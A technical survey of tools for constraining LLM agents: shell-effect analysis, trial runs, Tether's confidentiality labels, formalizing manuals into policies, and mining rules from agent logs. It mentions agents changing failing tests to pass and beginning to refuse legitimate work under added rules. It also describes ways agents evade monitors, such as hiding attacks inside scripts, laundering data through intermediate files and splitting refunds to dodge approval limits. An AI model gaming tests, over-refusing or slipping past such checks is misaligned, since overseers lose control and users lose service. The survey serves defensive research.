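The text of a shell command may not be enough to tell whether running it is dangerous. In 2015, the updater for Steam, Valve's game store, had a bug in a script that saved the path of its own directory in a variable and later deleted everything in that directory. If the script failed to find the directory, the variable stayed empty, and the same command deleted every file the user was able to delete.

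*Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects*, by Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues, presents SaSh, a system that finds this bug without running the script. SaSh represents unknown values as symbols, follows the script's possible paths and updates a model of the file system after each command. A logic solver then checks whether a path can lead to a dangerous deletion. SaSh found the Steam bug in 4.8 seconds, although more than 340 lines separate the faulty assignment from the deletion. It gave no warning about this deletion for a repaired version that first checks whether the variable is empty. ShellCheck, a widely used tool that looks for suspicious patterns in a script's text, gives the same warning for both versions.

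Each prediction relies on a description of the command, similar to a Hoare triple. For example, the postcondition of the command that deletes a folder is that the path no longer exists. Using these descriptions, SaSh found 115 of 116 documented bugs in 61 scripts, while ShellCheck found 42. SaSh raised no false alarms on the repaired versions.

Lazarek and colleagues designed SaSh to find honest mistakes, and its assumptions are too permissive for a gate. It treats a command without a description as having no effect, so an unfamiliar program would pass. The researchers wrote the existing descriptions by hand. *Caruca* (2025) generates them automatically for Shseer, another analysis tool that needs the preconditions and postconditions of every command in a script. This helps with standard programs, but a script that the agent has just written has no ready-made description.

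### Trial runs and checkpoints

A trial run replaces prediction with observation. Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try*, describe `try`, a Linux tool that runs a command on top of the real file system but collects its changes in a separate layer. The user can then apply all of the changes, some of them or none. For example, this command previews a cleanup of temporary files:

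```
try -n find . -name '*tmp*' -delete
```

It might list the folder `tmp_build` and the file `tmp.log` as deleted, but both are still there. For the backup command above, `try` would show which of the five effects applies. Lamprou and colleagues built it to catch accidents and do not claim that it withstands programs written to get around it.

A user may not notice a mistake until long after approving a change. If she asks an agent to delete all log files in a folder, for instance, she may discover a week later that it also deleted those in the subfolders. For such cases, Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues (2025), in *NaSh*, propose a shell that accepts requests in ordinary language and keeps a checkpoint for every command:

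1. A language model turns the request into code, which the user can inspect and run again.
2. The code runs in a sandbox. It changes the real files, and NaSh saves the old version of each one.
3. NaSh summarizes which files the code created, changed or deleted.
4. The user can restore some or all of the old versions later, or discard them to free disk space.

A layer like the one in `try` hides new files from other programs until the user applies the changes, and after that she can no longer undo them. NaSh's checkpoints let her work with the new files and still undo the changes later. She can even undo one command and keep those that came after it, though this may cause conflicts. For example, if she undoes the installation of one program, a program installed later that needs it may stop working.

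NaSh cannot undo an email or a payment, so it blocks network access and contact with other running programs unless the user allows them. Gyawali and colleagues describe a design but report no measurements. The drawback for enforcing rules is that a forbidden change has already happened by the time anyone reviews it, and other programs may have used the altered files.

### Tether's labels

Tether replaces the user's review with a policy. Like `try`, it holds back a command's changes to files, which gives it some of the edit automaton's power. It also records system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or contact a server. From these calls, Tether infers a sequence of simpler actions, such as "copy this file" or "upload that one", and checks each against the policy. A proxy holds every network request until the policy permits it.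 Tether cannot take back a request once the proxy has released it, even if the policy rejects a later step of the same command.

The policy assigns each file a confidentiality label: Public, Internal, Sensitive or Secret, in rising order. The agent also has a label, which reflects what it has read so far. In simplified form, the labels change as follows:

```
copy a to b:     label(b) = label(a)
agent reads a:   label(agent) = max(label(agent), label(a))
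agent writes b:  label(b) = max(label(b), label(agent))
```

Suppose an agent may upload a public status report, `report.txt`, but must not upload the company's inventory, `servers.csv`, which is Sensitive:

1. The agent uploads `report.txt`. The file is Public, so Tether allows this.
2. The agent copies the inventory over `report.txt`. Tether allows this too, and the report becomes Sensitive.
3. The agent repeats the command from step 1. Tether blocks it.

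A checker that examines only the text of one command cannot distinguish step 3 from step 1. Tether needs one rule, which allows only Public files to be uploaded. The rule still works if the agent first passes the inventory through several other files.

Tether policies are written in Lean, so policy writers can prove statements about runs of any length. Sistla and colleagues proved seven statements about their 24-rule policy, including that Secret data never reaches an agent that starts without any. These proofs assume that Tether infers the right actions from the system calls. To test this assumption, the researchers ran randomly generated file operations and had another agent attack the system. Attacks succeeded in 40% of cases against the first version and in none against the third.

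The main evaluation replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest for system administration and LinuxArena for software engineering. It compared Tether with Auto Mode, a language-model judge that reviews commands in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. The judge used Claude Sonnet 5.

| Monitor | Attacks blocked, of 344 | Harmless runs blocked, of 1,590 |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% | 4.7% |
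| Auto Mode | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| Auto Mode with Tether's policy as text | 89.2% | 3.5% |

Auto Mode did not detect attacks hidden inside scripts, which Tether can follow through the scripts' system calls. Of Tether's 74 false alarms, 50 were unrequested edits to protected files, which a cautious administrator might want to block anyway. Another 17 came from broad searches that incidentally opened confidential files. Tether cannot tell from system calls whether a program used the contents of a file it opened.

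The perfect score applies only to attacks that Tether can model. The comparison excluded runs with background processes or databases, which Tether can block but not follow in detail. It also excluded attacks that depend on meaning, such as sabotaging code in a file that the agent is allowed to edit. According to Sistla and colleagues, 28.2% of the runs in MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% of those in LinuxArena require a judge that evaluates content. The researchers used runs from the benchmarks to refine their policy, so a policy for a new workplace would probably raise more false alarms at first.

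### Typed tools in place of the shell

The inventory rule is easier to write if the agent has separate tools for copying, writing and uploading files. Sistla and colleagues demonstrate this in Dogwood, AWS's language for rules about past calls. Simplified, the rule is:

```
forbid upload(f)
if copy_file("servers.csv", f) occurred in the past 24 hours
   and no write_file(f) has occurred since
```

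The variable `f` can stand for any file. If the agent has only a general shell tool, the record of past calls contains lines of text instead of file names. Dogwood cannot extract a name from an earlier command, so the closest rule has to quote the whole copy command:

```
forbid uploading "report.txt"
if shell("cp servers.csv report.txt") occurred in the past 24 hours
```

This version covers one destination and one way of writing the command. Any other command that makes the same copy gets past it.

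The rule for typed tools has a gap as well, because it misses an inventory that reaches `f` through an intermediate file. Dogwood needs a separate pattern for each possible chain of copies. With *m* tools that can copy data and chains of up to *k* copies, the number of patterns is

m + m² + … + mᵏ.

With three tools and up to three copies, there are already 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 sequences, and a chain of four copies would still not be covered. Labels like Tether's solve this problem with one rule. They would also be easier to maintain with typed tools, since each call already specifies the files it affects.

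Li's ShellPlan is a compromise between a shell and typed tools. It accepts a limited part of the shell's language, translates each command into a typed plan, and checks the arguments against descriptions of what each program may do. It then runs that same plan without a shell, so the command text is not parsed again and cannot be interpreted differently after the check. In tests with ten models, none of 90 attacks succeeded, compared with 62 without a guard. The agents completed 74 of 100 harmless tasks, down from 93. The six frontier models completed 56 of their 60 tasks, but the four smaller ones completed only 18 of 40, perhaps because they were worse at rewriting refused commands in a form that ShellPlan accepts.

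Typed tools are a better choice than a shell for an agent with a narrow job. If the shop wants its agent to compile monthly refund figures, it can provide a `refund_report(month)` tool and no shell. A coding agent cannot avoid the problem this way, because its work includes running new programs. Even `run_tests()`, a tool with no arguments, runs whatever code the test files contain, and the agent may have just written that code.

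## Turning written procedures into formal rules

Typed tools make rules easier to write, but someone still has to extract the rules from a manual written for people. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* requires this translation to have coverage, meaning that every relevant requirement in the manual has a formal rule, and faithfulness, meaning that every rule follows from the requirement it encodes. Some sentences in a manual are too ambiguous to translate faithfully until their authors decide what they meant.

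### A refund manual, line by line

Suppose the shop's refund manual contains six instructions:

1. Identify the customer before you open an order.
2. Send refunds to the original payment method or to a gift card the customer holds.
3. Refund a late return only if the delay was reasonable.
4. Get a manager's approval for any refund over $100.
5. Pay urgent refunds at once.
6. Apologize for the trouble, and never promise a date for the money.

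In the table, *c* is a customer, *o* an order, *a* an amount and *m* a payment method. `ONCE` means "at some earlier point".

| Line | Formal version | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `¬read(c) W identify(c)` | none |
| 2 | before `refund(o, a, m)`: `m = paid_with(o)`, or `m` is a gift card in the owner's profile | none |
| 3 | before `refund(o, a, m)`: `late(o) → reasonable_delay(o)` | "late" and "reasonable" have no definition |
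| 4 | before `refund(o, a, m)`: `a > 100 → ONCE approve(o, a)` | the agent can split a refund |
| 5 | `G (urgent_request(o) → X refund(o))` | "urgent" has no definition, and the rule conflicts with line 4 |
| 6 | no rule on tool calls | it concerns speech |

Lines 1 and 2 are R1 and R2. They translate cleanly because the shop's tools and database already contain the facts they mention.

For line 3, the shop could accept returns up to 14 days late, list valid excuses, or have a manager decide each case. A fixed limit is easy to check but excludes a customer who spent three weeks in hospital. A list of excuses requires a judge to read the customer's explanation, and the shop has to decide whether to believe it. A translator who picks one of these options without telling the shop is setting the shop's policy.

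To apply a travel manual's rule on business class, *MENTOR* uses a language model, which follows plain-language instructions to fill in a yes-or-no field for urgency. The formal rule is exact, but what counts as "urgent" depends on those instructions and on how the model interprets them.

Line 4 lets the agent refund $150 without approval by splitting it into two refunds of $75. Like R3, it needs a running total, in this case for each order.

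Lines 4 and 5 conflict when a customer urgently requests a $150 refund that no manager has approved. Line 5 requires the refund to be the next call, and line 4 forbids it. A solver can find the conflict if it starts from such a request, but only the shop can decide which rule takes priority. The shop might decide that "at once" means "immediately after any approval".

A gate that checks only tool calls cannot enforce line 6. A judge could look for promised dates in the agent's replies, and the application could add the apology from a template.

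### NOMOS: finding rules that cannot work

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, compile a manual into a gate in four passes:

1. A program splits the manual into clauses.
2. A language model turns each clause into candidate rules of the form "block these tools when this condition holds". It has to choose the condition from a fixed vocabulary. The model repeats this pass five times.
3. A program checks every candidate for defects, repairs or rejects the faulty ones, and keeps those that win a majority vote across the five attempts.
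4. A program saves the remaining rules, each with the sentence it came from.

The researchers tested NOMOS on the airline and retail manuals of τ²-bench, using an open 26-billion-parameter model as the translator. Structural defects appeared in 29 of the 79 candidate rules for airline and 7 of the 53 for retail. After the program merged duplicates, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained.

One defect concerned the retail manual's version of R1. The model wrote a rule that blocked every tool until the agent had identified the customer, including the two lookup tools that identify customers. No conversation could ever have got past this rule. NOMOS finds such deadlocks with a table that lists, for each condition *p*, the tools that can clear it. It then corrects the set *T* of blocked tools:

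T′ = T \ Enable(p)

Other candidates required the customer's approval to look up a flight's status, or tested an argument that the tool does not have. Yu and colleagues switched off all the checks in an experiment on a separate set of candidates. Eight of the 14 resulting airline rules and three of the five retail rules could never work. A frontier model made some of the same mistakes. One of its rules would have blocked all 14 airline tools until the customer logged in, but the airline has no login tool.

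These checks can't detect a rule that works but misstates the procedure. One telecom manual required agents to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment. The model turned this into a ban on requesting payment while a bill is overdue, which is when a request is appropriate. NOMOS found the mistake by replaying recorded runs of an agent that had no gate. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs.

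During a run, the gate accepts facts only from tool results and the user's own messages. A record that the agent created could satisfy Agent-C's confirmation rule, but NOMOS ignores an agent's claim that the customer agreed. Each confirmation covers only one attempt, so if a booking fails because of a badly formatted date, the agent has to ask again.

Yu and colleagues measured violations with a separate set of handwritten rules. With the gate, the share of data-changing calls that broke a rule fell from 66.3% to 2.6% on airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% on retail tasks. The figures without the gate depend on how one reads the manual. If a single "yes" from the customer can cover several announced changes, the airline figure is 36.8% instead of 66.3%.

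The compiler produced candidate rules for 6 of the 8 sections in the airline manual and 8 of the 12 in the retail manual. The final retail policy omits R2, the rule about where refunds may go. This omission and the lack of a ban on exchanging an item for itself account for 21 of the 40 remaining retail violations.

The compiler also requires people to prepare the vocabulary (34 conditions for three τ²-bench domains), write the code that decides each condition, and fill in the tables that the checks use. People therefore do much of the interpretation before the model reads the manual. For example, if nobody has defined "reasonable delay" as a condition, the model cannot write a rule about it.

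### The Cedar pipeline: a generator and two critics

Mondl and colleagues use a language model to write whole rules in Cedar from the agent's instructions, the tool descriptions and the policy documents. Cedar's analysis tools check the draft, and language models compare it with the source text. The generating model revises the draft in response to both.

Mondl and colleagues tested the pipeline on MedAgentBench, a benchmark for agents that work with electronic patient records. An earlier team had written an 88-rule safety policy for it and coded 23 of the rules by hand. Mondl and colleagues report that their Cedar rules cover more of the 88, but they infer this from how many recorded runs the rules would have blocked. In one set of 300 ordinary runs, the hand-coded rules had already prevented every violation they covered, and the Cedar rules would have blocked 167 of the runs.

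A high block rate is weak evidence of a good translation. In the same set, the Cedar rules blocked 85 of the 86 runs that tried to change a record, but a policy that banned all changes would have blocked all 86. The two rules that fired most often require the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before changing a record. A live agent might have done both after a refusal, but these runs were recordings, so the test could not show whether it would.

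The written policy was also incomplete. Only 15 of the 29 blocking rules that fired came from its text. Claude Opus 4.7 transcribed the other 14 into Cedar from the earlier team's server code. In a shop, someone would have to find the rules missing from the policy in old software or ask the staff.

### MENTOR: comparing rules with test traces

MENTOR's translation loop uses three language-model agents. The translator writes formal rules from the manual. The evaluator writes example traces from the same manual and labels each one as compliant or not. A program applies the rules to the traces and reports every disagreement with the labels. The translator can revise a rule or contest a label by citing the manual, and the orchestrator settles any remaining disputes. The loop ends when the rules and labels agree or after a fixed number of rounds.

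For example, in a test trace, an agent might check the distance from Toronto to Montreal and then book a train from Toronto to Chicago. The manual requires a distance check for the route being booked, so the correct label is "not compliant". A rule that ignores the route would accept the trace, and this mismatch with the label would reveal the error in the rule.

The researchers acknowledge that agreement between the translator and the evaluator does not prove the rules are correct. Both read the same text, and if they misread a sentence in the same way, the tests will pass. The loop can also run without a person, so a model may end up defining "reasonable" if the manual doesn't.

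The researchers measured translation quality indirectly, by comparing how well agents performed under rules from different translators. On the company-operations tasks, the Qwen3-8B agent succeeded in all three runs on 64% of tasks with rules from Claude Opus 5, 68% with rules from GPT-5.5, and 34% with rules from a Claude Sonnet model. On the retail tasks, Sonnet's rules did best, with 46% against 39% for each of the others. A translator that handles one manual well may therefore do worse on another.

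### How accurate the translations are

Early results showed that a model's translation can be formally valid but have the wrong meaning. In *Planetarium*, Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024) asked models to translate descriptions of simple planning tasks, such as stacking blocks, into a formal planning language. Of GPT-4o's translations, 96.1% had valid syntax and 94.4% described a problem that planning software could solve, but only 24.8% described the right problem. For example, a model might translate a request for a tower of three blocks into a solvable problem about a tower of two.

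Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck for safe agents, citing a range of 24.8% to 34.2% for GPT-4o's translations into this language. These percentages are mainly of historical interest because GPT-4o is now far behind the best models. In 2025, Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec rules that a model had written for household agents. Yu and colleagues cite Wang's results as 95.6% precision and 71.0% recall, so the rules were usually right when they flagged something but missed more than a quarter of what they should have caught.

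*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues, first released in November 2025) describes an AWS service that checks a chatbot's answers against a formalized policy. Language models translate the policy once. For each answer, three models separately translate its claims, and a solver tests whether the translations agree and whether the policy implies the claims. By default, the service approves a claim only if all three translations support it.

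The service made 1,689 decisions using policies that nobody had corrected by hand. It wrongly approved 10 answers, so An and colleagues report a soundness of 99.4%:

soundness = 1 − (wrong approvals) / (all decisions)

The service was cautious and approved only 169 of the 1,131 correct answers, a recall of 14.9%. Its soundness of 99% does not measure translation accuracy, because a service that approved nothing would have a soundness of 100%.

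Human review helped in a small case study of Ryanair's refund policy. Before the review, the service approved 11 of 44 correct answers and 2 wrong ones. After several person-hours of corrections, it approved 20 correct answers and no wrong ones. Only about a third of the tests were new to the reviewers, so the improvement may be smaller on other questions.

The reviewers faced problems like those in the invented manual. The policy offers a possible refund after a five-hour delay but doesn't make clear whether a passenger who flew anyway can claim it. It also denies refunds to passengers who miss a flight that operated, but a later section makes exceptions, such as for passengers denied boarding. The automatic translation had turned the general statement into a rule without exceptions.

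A common way to find such errors is back-translation, in which a model describes a formal rule in ordinary language without seeing the original sentence. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) found 26 of 31 translation errors with this kind of check. The other five dropped a condition or named the wrong object but stayed close to the original wording. Such an error could shorten "a gift card the customer holds" to "a gift card", which is the loophole in Kamath and colleagues' version of R2.

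Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, formalize the back-translation and use a formal tool to test whether the two formal versions are equivalent. In trials on two Texas legal codes with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, rules that failed the test showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much drift in meaning as rules that passed. The test is therefore useful for choosing which rules a person should read first, but it will not detect a misreading that stays the same through both translations.

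### Whether errors merely move into the policy

A skeptic can argue that formalization only moves mistakes from the agent to the policy, and may make them worse. An agent might misread the refund rule in one conversation out of ten, but a gate without R2 allows every refund to the wrong card, and people may trust the gate because it is formal. Dantas and colleagues call this problem false assurance.

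The usual argument for a formal policy is that it is fixed, inspectable and reused. NOMOS provides good evidence that a fixed policy is easier to repair. All three remaining violations on the airline tasks involved the same rule about baggage charges, so one correction could remove them all. The mistaken telecom rule was also easy to find because it blocked nearly every legitimate request. But a fixed policy also makes an undetected mistake more harmful, because the mistake affects every customer in the same situation.

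Inspection works best for faults in a rule's structure. In *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026), automatic checks of formal rules found every structural fault the researchers had planted. Language models that reviewed ordinary code and prompts found an unreachable rule among 64 rules in only 2 or 3 of 10 cases.

Errors in a rule's meaning are harder to spot, even for people. The airline manual forbids changing basic economy flights but allows cabin upgrades on them. NOMOS's rule blocked both, and so did the handwritten rule that Yu and colleagues used to check it, so comparing the two could not reveal the mistake. At first, the handwritten retail rules also missed a refund to the wrong card. The researchers found both errors by having another language model review individual calls and comparing its verdicts with the records.

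Formal rules can be reused across models and conversations. Yu and colleagues applied the same ten airline rules to a second agent model, Llama 3.3 70B, without recompiling them, and its task success rose from 22.8% to 46.8%. Likewise, the several person-hours of work on Ryanair's policy would not need repeating until the airline changes the policy.

The reply is therefore convincing for rules that exist and that someone tests, but much weaker for missing rules. A rule that blocks too much produces refusals and complaints, while a missing rule produces no signal at the gate, and checks on the existing rules cannot reveal it. The shop needs a separate list of every sentence in the manual, with the rule that covers it or the reason it has none. For R2, such a list would have shown the gap before the first refund.

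## Learning rules from agent logs

Some rules don't appear in any manual because everyone who does the job takes them for granted. Specification mining looks for such rules in recorded traces of past runs by inferring an automaton or formula that the traces satisfy. Ammons, Bodík and Larus introduced this approach for ordinary programs in *Mining Specifications* (2002).

The approach assumes that software in daily use mostly works correctly. The researchers' project page, *Specification Mining*, summarizes this assumption as "Common behavior is correct behavior."

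A miner also has to generalize beyond its data. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that no method can reliably identify an automaton's language from correct examples alone. For example, a log of runs in which the agent reads one, two or three orders fits both a limit of three and no limit. Ammons and colleagues avoid the problem by estimating how likely each step is and removing unlikely ones, which also removes occasional bugs. They cut each trace into pieces that concern the same few objects, such as one network connection. In a shop, a piece would be the tool calls for one customer, for the same reason that R1 needs a copy of its automaton for each customer.

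### A graph from four traces

Suppose the shop has four recorded runs, where `find` looks up a customer and `email` sends a message:

| Run | Calls |
|---|---|
| A | find, read, refund, email |
| B | find, read, refund, email |
| C | find, read, email |
| D | find, read, refund, read, email |

The simplest miner counts which call follows which:

| Last call | Next call (times recorded) |
|---|---|
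| none yet | find (4) |
| find | read (4) |
| read | refund (3), email (2) |
| refund | email (2), read (1) |

These counts define a graph with one state for each possible last call and one for the start. Every path reaches `find` before `read`, so the graph contains a version of R1, though without the match between the customer and the order's owner. It also accepts a run that nobody recorded:

find, read, refund, read, refund, email

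The graph accepts this run because each step occurs somewhere in the log and the graph tracks only the last call. The run might refund two different items, or it might refund the same item twice. The graph would also accept a run with a hundred refunds, for the same reason. A miner that accepted only the recorded sequences would avoid this problem, but it would reject almost every new conversation.

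Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues build such graphs for language-model agents in *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026). They also drop any step that occurs only once in the log, unless it is the only way to continue. In the example, this removes the step from `refund` back to `read`. The graph then rejects the double refund, but it also rejects run D, in which the agent checked the order after refunding it.

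### Turning messages into event types

Agent traces contain free text, so two messages are rarely identical. A miner that treated each distinct message as its own event would find almost no repetition, so it has to group messages into a small set of event types. Cho and colleagues group them by fixed rules. A tool call becomes the tool's name, a shell command becomes its command word, and any other message becomes a combination of its sender and content type. On twelve public datasets, these rules produced 6 to 42 event types and graphs with 7 to 43 states.

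How log entries are grouped into events determines which rules a miner can find. If every refund becomes the event `refund`, a refund to the original card looks the same as one to a stranger's card, so the miner can't find R2 however much data it has.

The graphs accepted nearly every step of new runs from the same datasets. On the eight real datasets with recorded outcomes, they rejected every random sequence and at least 99.9% of shuffled runs. They were worst at detecting a missing step, rejecting 61% to 98% of runs with one event deleted, depending on the dataset. The four-trace graph has the same weakness, because deleting the refund from run A gives run C.

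### Predicting the next step and failure

Cho and colleagues tested whether the graphs help predict an agent's next step. They gave GPT-4.1 mini the beginning of a recorded run and asked for the next event. They also gave it either likely continuations from the graph or typical workflows from Agent Workflow Memory, an earlier method that learns only from successful runs. The table shows the share of correct predictions.

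| Dataset | Workflow Memory | Graph |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena (websites) | 65.5% | 81.2% |
| OSWorld (desktop programs) | 55.0% | 70.7% |
| SWE-agent (coding) | 67.7% | 70.5% |
| SWE-smith (coding, synthetic) | 74.7% | 100.0% |
| τ²-bench telecom | 28.5% | 45.6% |
| τ²-bench retail | 52.9% | 65.1% |
| τ²-bench airline | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| ATBench (safety) | 47.8% | 62.5% |

The advantage depends on how the prompt presents the graph. On the retail tasks, three other formats scored between 49% and 52%, slightly below Workflow Memory. The researchers used those same tasks to choose the best format, so the other seven rows are better evidence of the advantage.

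To predict failure, they measured how surprising each step of a run is. With the smoothing they use, the probability of event *a* after event *q* is

P(a | q) = (count of a after q + 1) / (count of all events after q + number of event types),

and the surprise is −log₂ P. In the four-trace example, a refund after `read` has a probability of (3 + 1)/(5 + 4) = 4/9, or 1.2 bits of surprise. A customer lookup after `read` never occurs in the log, so it has a probability of 1/9, or 3.2 bits.

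A classifier combined these values with details such as error rates and the number of visits to each state. The researchers scored it by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen failed run as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one, where guessing gives 50%. It reached 94% on the telecom tasks and 80% on SWE-agent. A classifier that used only run length and event counts reached 72% on SWE-agent, but the gap between the two classifiers shrank to two points in a more closely matched comparison.

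Whether the graph accepted a run predicted failure no better than guessing. A gate that blocked every call outside the graph would therefore be no more likely to block runs that fail than runs that succeed.

The researchers also tried stopping SWE-agent runs early. After seeing about a third of a run on average, their monitor scored 0.904 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. But 84% of these runs fail, so flagging every run would score 0.914. When judged by how well they ranked runs, the graph's features scored 66% at about that point. That is some help, but not enough to stop runs automatically.

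### ATLAS: a language model groups the events

Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, use a language model to group the events, in three stages:

1. The model reads all the runs and proposes categories for the agent's actions and the results.
2. It merges categories that mean the same thing.
3. It labels each step of each run with one action category and one result category.

An algorithm called Alergia learns a Markov chain, a graph with a probability on each arrow, from the recordings. It merges two points in the recordings only if similar events follow them. The chain can therefore distinguish the first lookup of an order from a later one, which a graph based only on the last call cannot do.

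The researchers applied ATLAS to an agent that tests the security of deliberately vulnerable machines. They recorded 20 runs of the agent with DeepSeek V4 Flash on each of 12 machines and used the resulting chains to guide two much smaller models. Each small model made five attempts per machine.

| Guidance | Ministral 8B, successes of 60 | Ministral 14B, successes of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 |
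| The most common successful path | 1 | 7 |
| A short strategy written from the chain | 5 | 7 |
| A longer guide written from the chain | 5 | 13 |
| One suggestion per step, following the chain | 17 | 23 |

The small models lost track of longer instructions, so it helped to have software track their position in the chain. The chains contain useful knowledge about the task. The experiment did not test hints taken directly from the recordings, so it is unclear how much the chains add beyond such hints. It also measured task success, and a chain that helps an agent succeed may still include steps that a policy should forbid.

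### Contracts from evidence about tools

Suresh Babu and Iyer (2026), in *Contract2Tool*, infer what each tool needs and produces, in place of a contract written by hand. A language model receives a tool's name, description, schema, documentation and recorded calls. It returns preconditions, effects and a risk label, all in a fixed vocabulary. The recordings show the state before and after each call, and for a successful call the effects are roughly

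effects = (facts known after the call) − (facts known before it).

Learning rules from logs helps where documentation is written for human readers. The documentation for a calendar search may describe the result as a list of events, but the tool that changes an event requires an event number. In the logs, the search returns that number. Preconditions are harder to infer from successful calls, because many facts are true before a call and the tool may require only some of them. Failed calls would help, but the experiments used mostly successful ones.

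The benchmark has 100 synthetic tools and 102 tasks. At each step, a filter uses the contracts to show the agent only tools that are useful next. In a test on 283 steps from the correct solutions, the filter showed the right tool 84.1% of the time when it used contracts that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote from documentation. Adding the recordings raised this to 100%.

| Tools shown to the agent | Tasks completed | Tokens per task |
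|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 77.5% | 26,172 |
| Five, chosen by keyword | 62.0% | 4,482 |
| Filtered with handwritten contracts | 99.0% | 2,532 |
| Filtered with learned contracts | 98.0% | 2,528 |

These figures are averages over four models. The recordings came mainly from correct solutions to the benchmark's own tasks, so they were unusually clean and relevant. Suresh Babu and Iyer warn that real logs may lack rare but important behavior, and they recommend human review for tools that send, delete or share data. The learned preconditions also specify only which facts must be available. For example, a contract for a refund tool could correctly require an order number and a payment method without requiring the payment method to be the original one.

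### Rules that mention data

To find R2, a miner has to compare values, such as the payment methods in the refund and the order. *Mining Beyond the Bools* (Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that mines formulas covering both the sequence of events and the data. The program first searches for simple functions, such as "add 1", that explain how each value changes from one step to the next. It then searches for the shortest temporal formulas that hold in every successful trace and in no failed one.

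They tested it on simple games, not on language-model agents. In one game, a player crosses a frozen lake with three holes. From two successful and two failed traces, the program learned that the player must eventually reach the goal, which is correct, and that the player must never move up, which is wrong but fits all four traces. A player following these rules walked straight down into a hole. After adding this failure, the program learned to avoid two of the holes. The next player fell into the third, and from that failure the program learned the right rule:

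G ¬(player = hole 0 ∨ player = hole 1 ∨ player = hole 2)

The rule compares positions instead of listing forbidden squares, so it also works on other boards. With 12 successful and 12 failed traces, the program's rules won on all 50 test boards. The best rival method, which had 1,000 successful traces but no failed ones, won on 42. On a game with a cliff, however, rules learned only from boards with a low cliff won on just 17 of 50 boards with varied cliffs.

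Rules learned from runs of ordinary software are often accidental too. *Template-Free Dynamic Invariant Detection* (2026) examined the output of Daikon, a widely used tool that looks for relations between a program's variables. Of the sampled relations, 76% held in the recorded runs but not in general. The share was 18% for Oca, which uses a language model to read the program's code and propose relations. Information about a program's purpose seems to help a tool exclude accidental relations.

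### LogicGuard's critic

In *LogicGuard*, Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo (2025) use one language model as a critic of another. The critic reads a complete run and proposes temporal rules that would have prevented its mistakes. An automaton then enforces them. In the video game Minecraft, one such rule stops the agent from making a tool it already has:

G (has_wooden_pickaxe → X ¬craft_wooden_pickaxe)

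On 100 simulated household tasks, GPT-4.1 completed 47% without the critic and 72% with it. The critic worked on failed tasks for up to two rounds, so some of the gain may come from extra attempts. In a small Minecraft test, the share of failed actions fell from 23% to 4.5%.

Many of LogicGuard's rules come from error messages, such as the one the agent gets when it tries to soak a rag with the tap off. A refund to the wrong card produces no error, so the critic would have to recognize the mistake by itself. LogicGuard also deletes a rule that blocks the agent too often, in case the rule is wrong. This is sensible for a rule about efficiency, but if R2 could be deleted this way, an agent that kept trying to refund to PayPal would eventually succeed. In Gokhale and colleagues' design, experts write the safety rules, and the critic learns the rules about performance.

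### What agents do and what they may do

A rule mined from agent logs describes what agents usually do. It matches a policy, which specifies what they may do, only if the agents in the log mostly behaved well.

Suppose customers normally give an order number when they write to the shop, and the agent usually reads the order immediately. Of 1,000 recorded runs, 999 start with `read` and one starts with `find`. The miner keeps the step from the start to `read` and drops the step to `find` because it occurs only once. A gate built from this graph would block the one run that identified its customer and allow the 999 that broke R1.

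Such habits are plausible, since Qwen3-32B without a guard broke at least one rule in 62% of retail runs in Kamath and colleagues' tests, though not necessarily the same rule each time. It was reasonable to assume that common behavior is correct for programs that people had tested and used for years, but it is much less reasonable for a new agent.

Run D shows the opposite error. The agent was careful to check the order after a refund, but the miner treats this check as an anomaly because it happened only once. The miner would do the same if an agent correctly stopped a refund because of a rare kind of fraud.

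Larger logs don't solve this problem, because they only describe bad habits more precisely. Next-step prediction scores also measure how well a graph describes what agents do. In one comparison on the retail tasks, a graph built only from successful runs predicted slightly worse than one built from all runs, 50.3% against 52.2%. This makes sense if the aim is to predict what an agent will do, including its mistakes. A mined graph is therefore better suited to alerting staff when a new model behaves differently from the old one than to blocking tool calls.

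### Labels, reviewers and questions

To turn a mined rule into a policy, the miner needs information about which behavior is acceptable. People can supply it by labeling runs, as in *AutoSpec* by Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026). AutoSpec starts with rules that experts wrote in AgentSpec and compares them with runs that people marked as safe or unsafe. If a rule blocks every destructive file command, for example, people may mark some of the blocked runs as safe because they only deleted temporary files. AutoSpec searches for a predicate that separates these runs from the dangerous ones and adds an exception:

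block if destructive(e) ∧ ¬temporary_file(e)

On 291 runs, the revised rules reached F1 scores of 0.98 for coding agents and 0.93 for household agents. AutoSpec chooses from a list of 16 to 24 predicates per field, so it could not learn R2 unless someone had already written a predicate that compares payment methods.

*AgentGuard* (Dai and Wang, 2026) derives 15 rules from failures alone, using 461 reviewed mistakes by coding agents. Each rule has a trigger, a forbidden action, exceptions and a safer alternative. One rule forbids changing a failing test to make it pass, unless the user asked for the test to be corrected. On 100 other tasks, each with a deliberate trap, the rules reduced the share of abnormal runs by Claude Haiku 4.5 from 69.0% to 26.7%. Success rose from 21.7% to 35.0%, but the agent began to refuse some legitimate work. The rules are instructions in the prompt, so the agent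 can ignore them. A gate could enforce some of them, but to enforce the rule about tests it would need a predicate for whether the user asked for the change.

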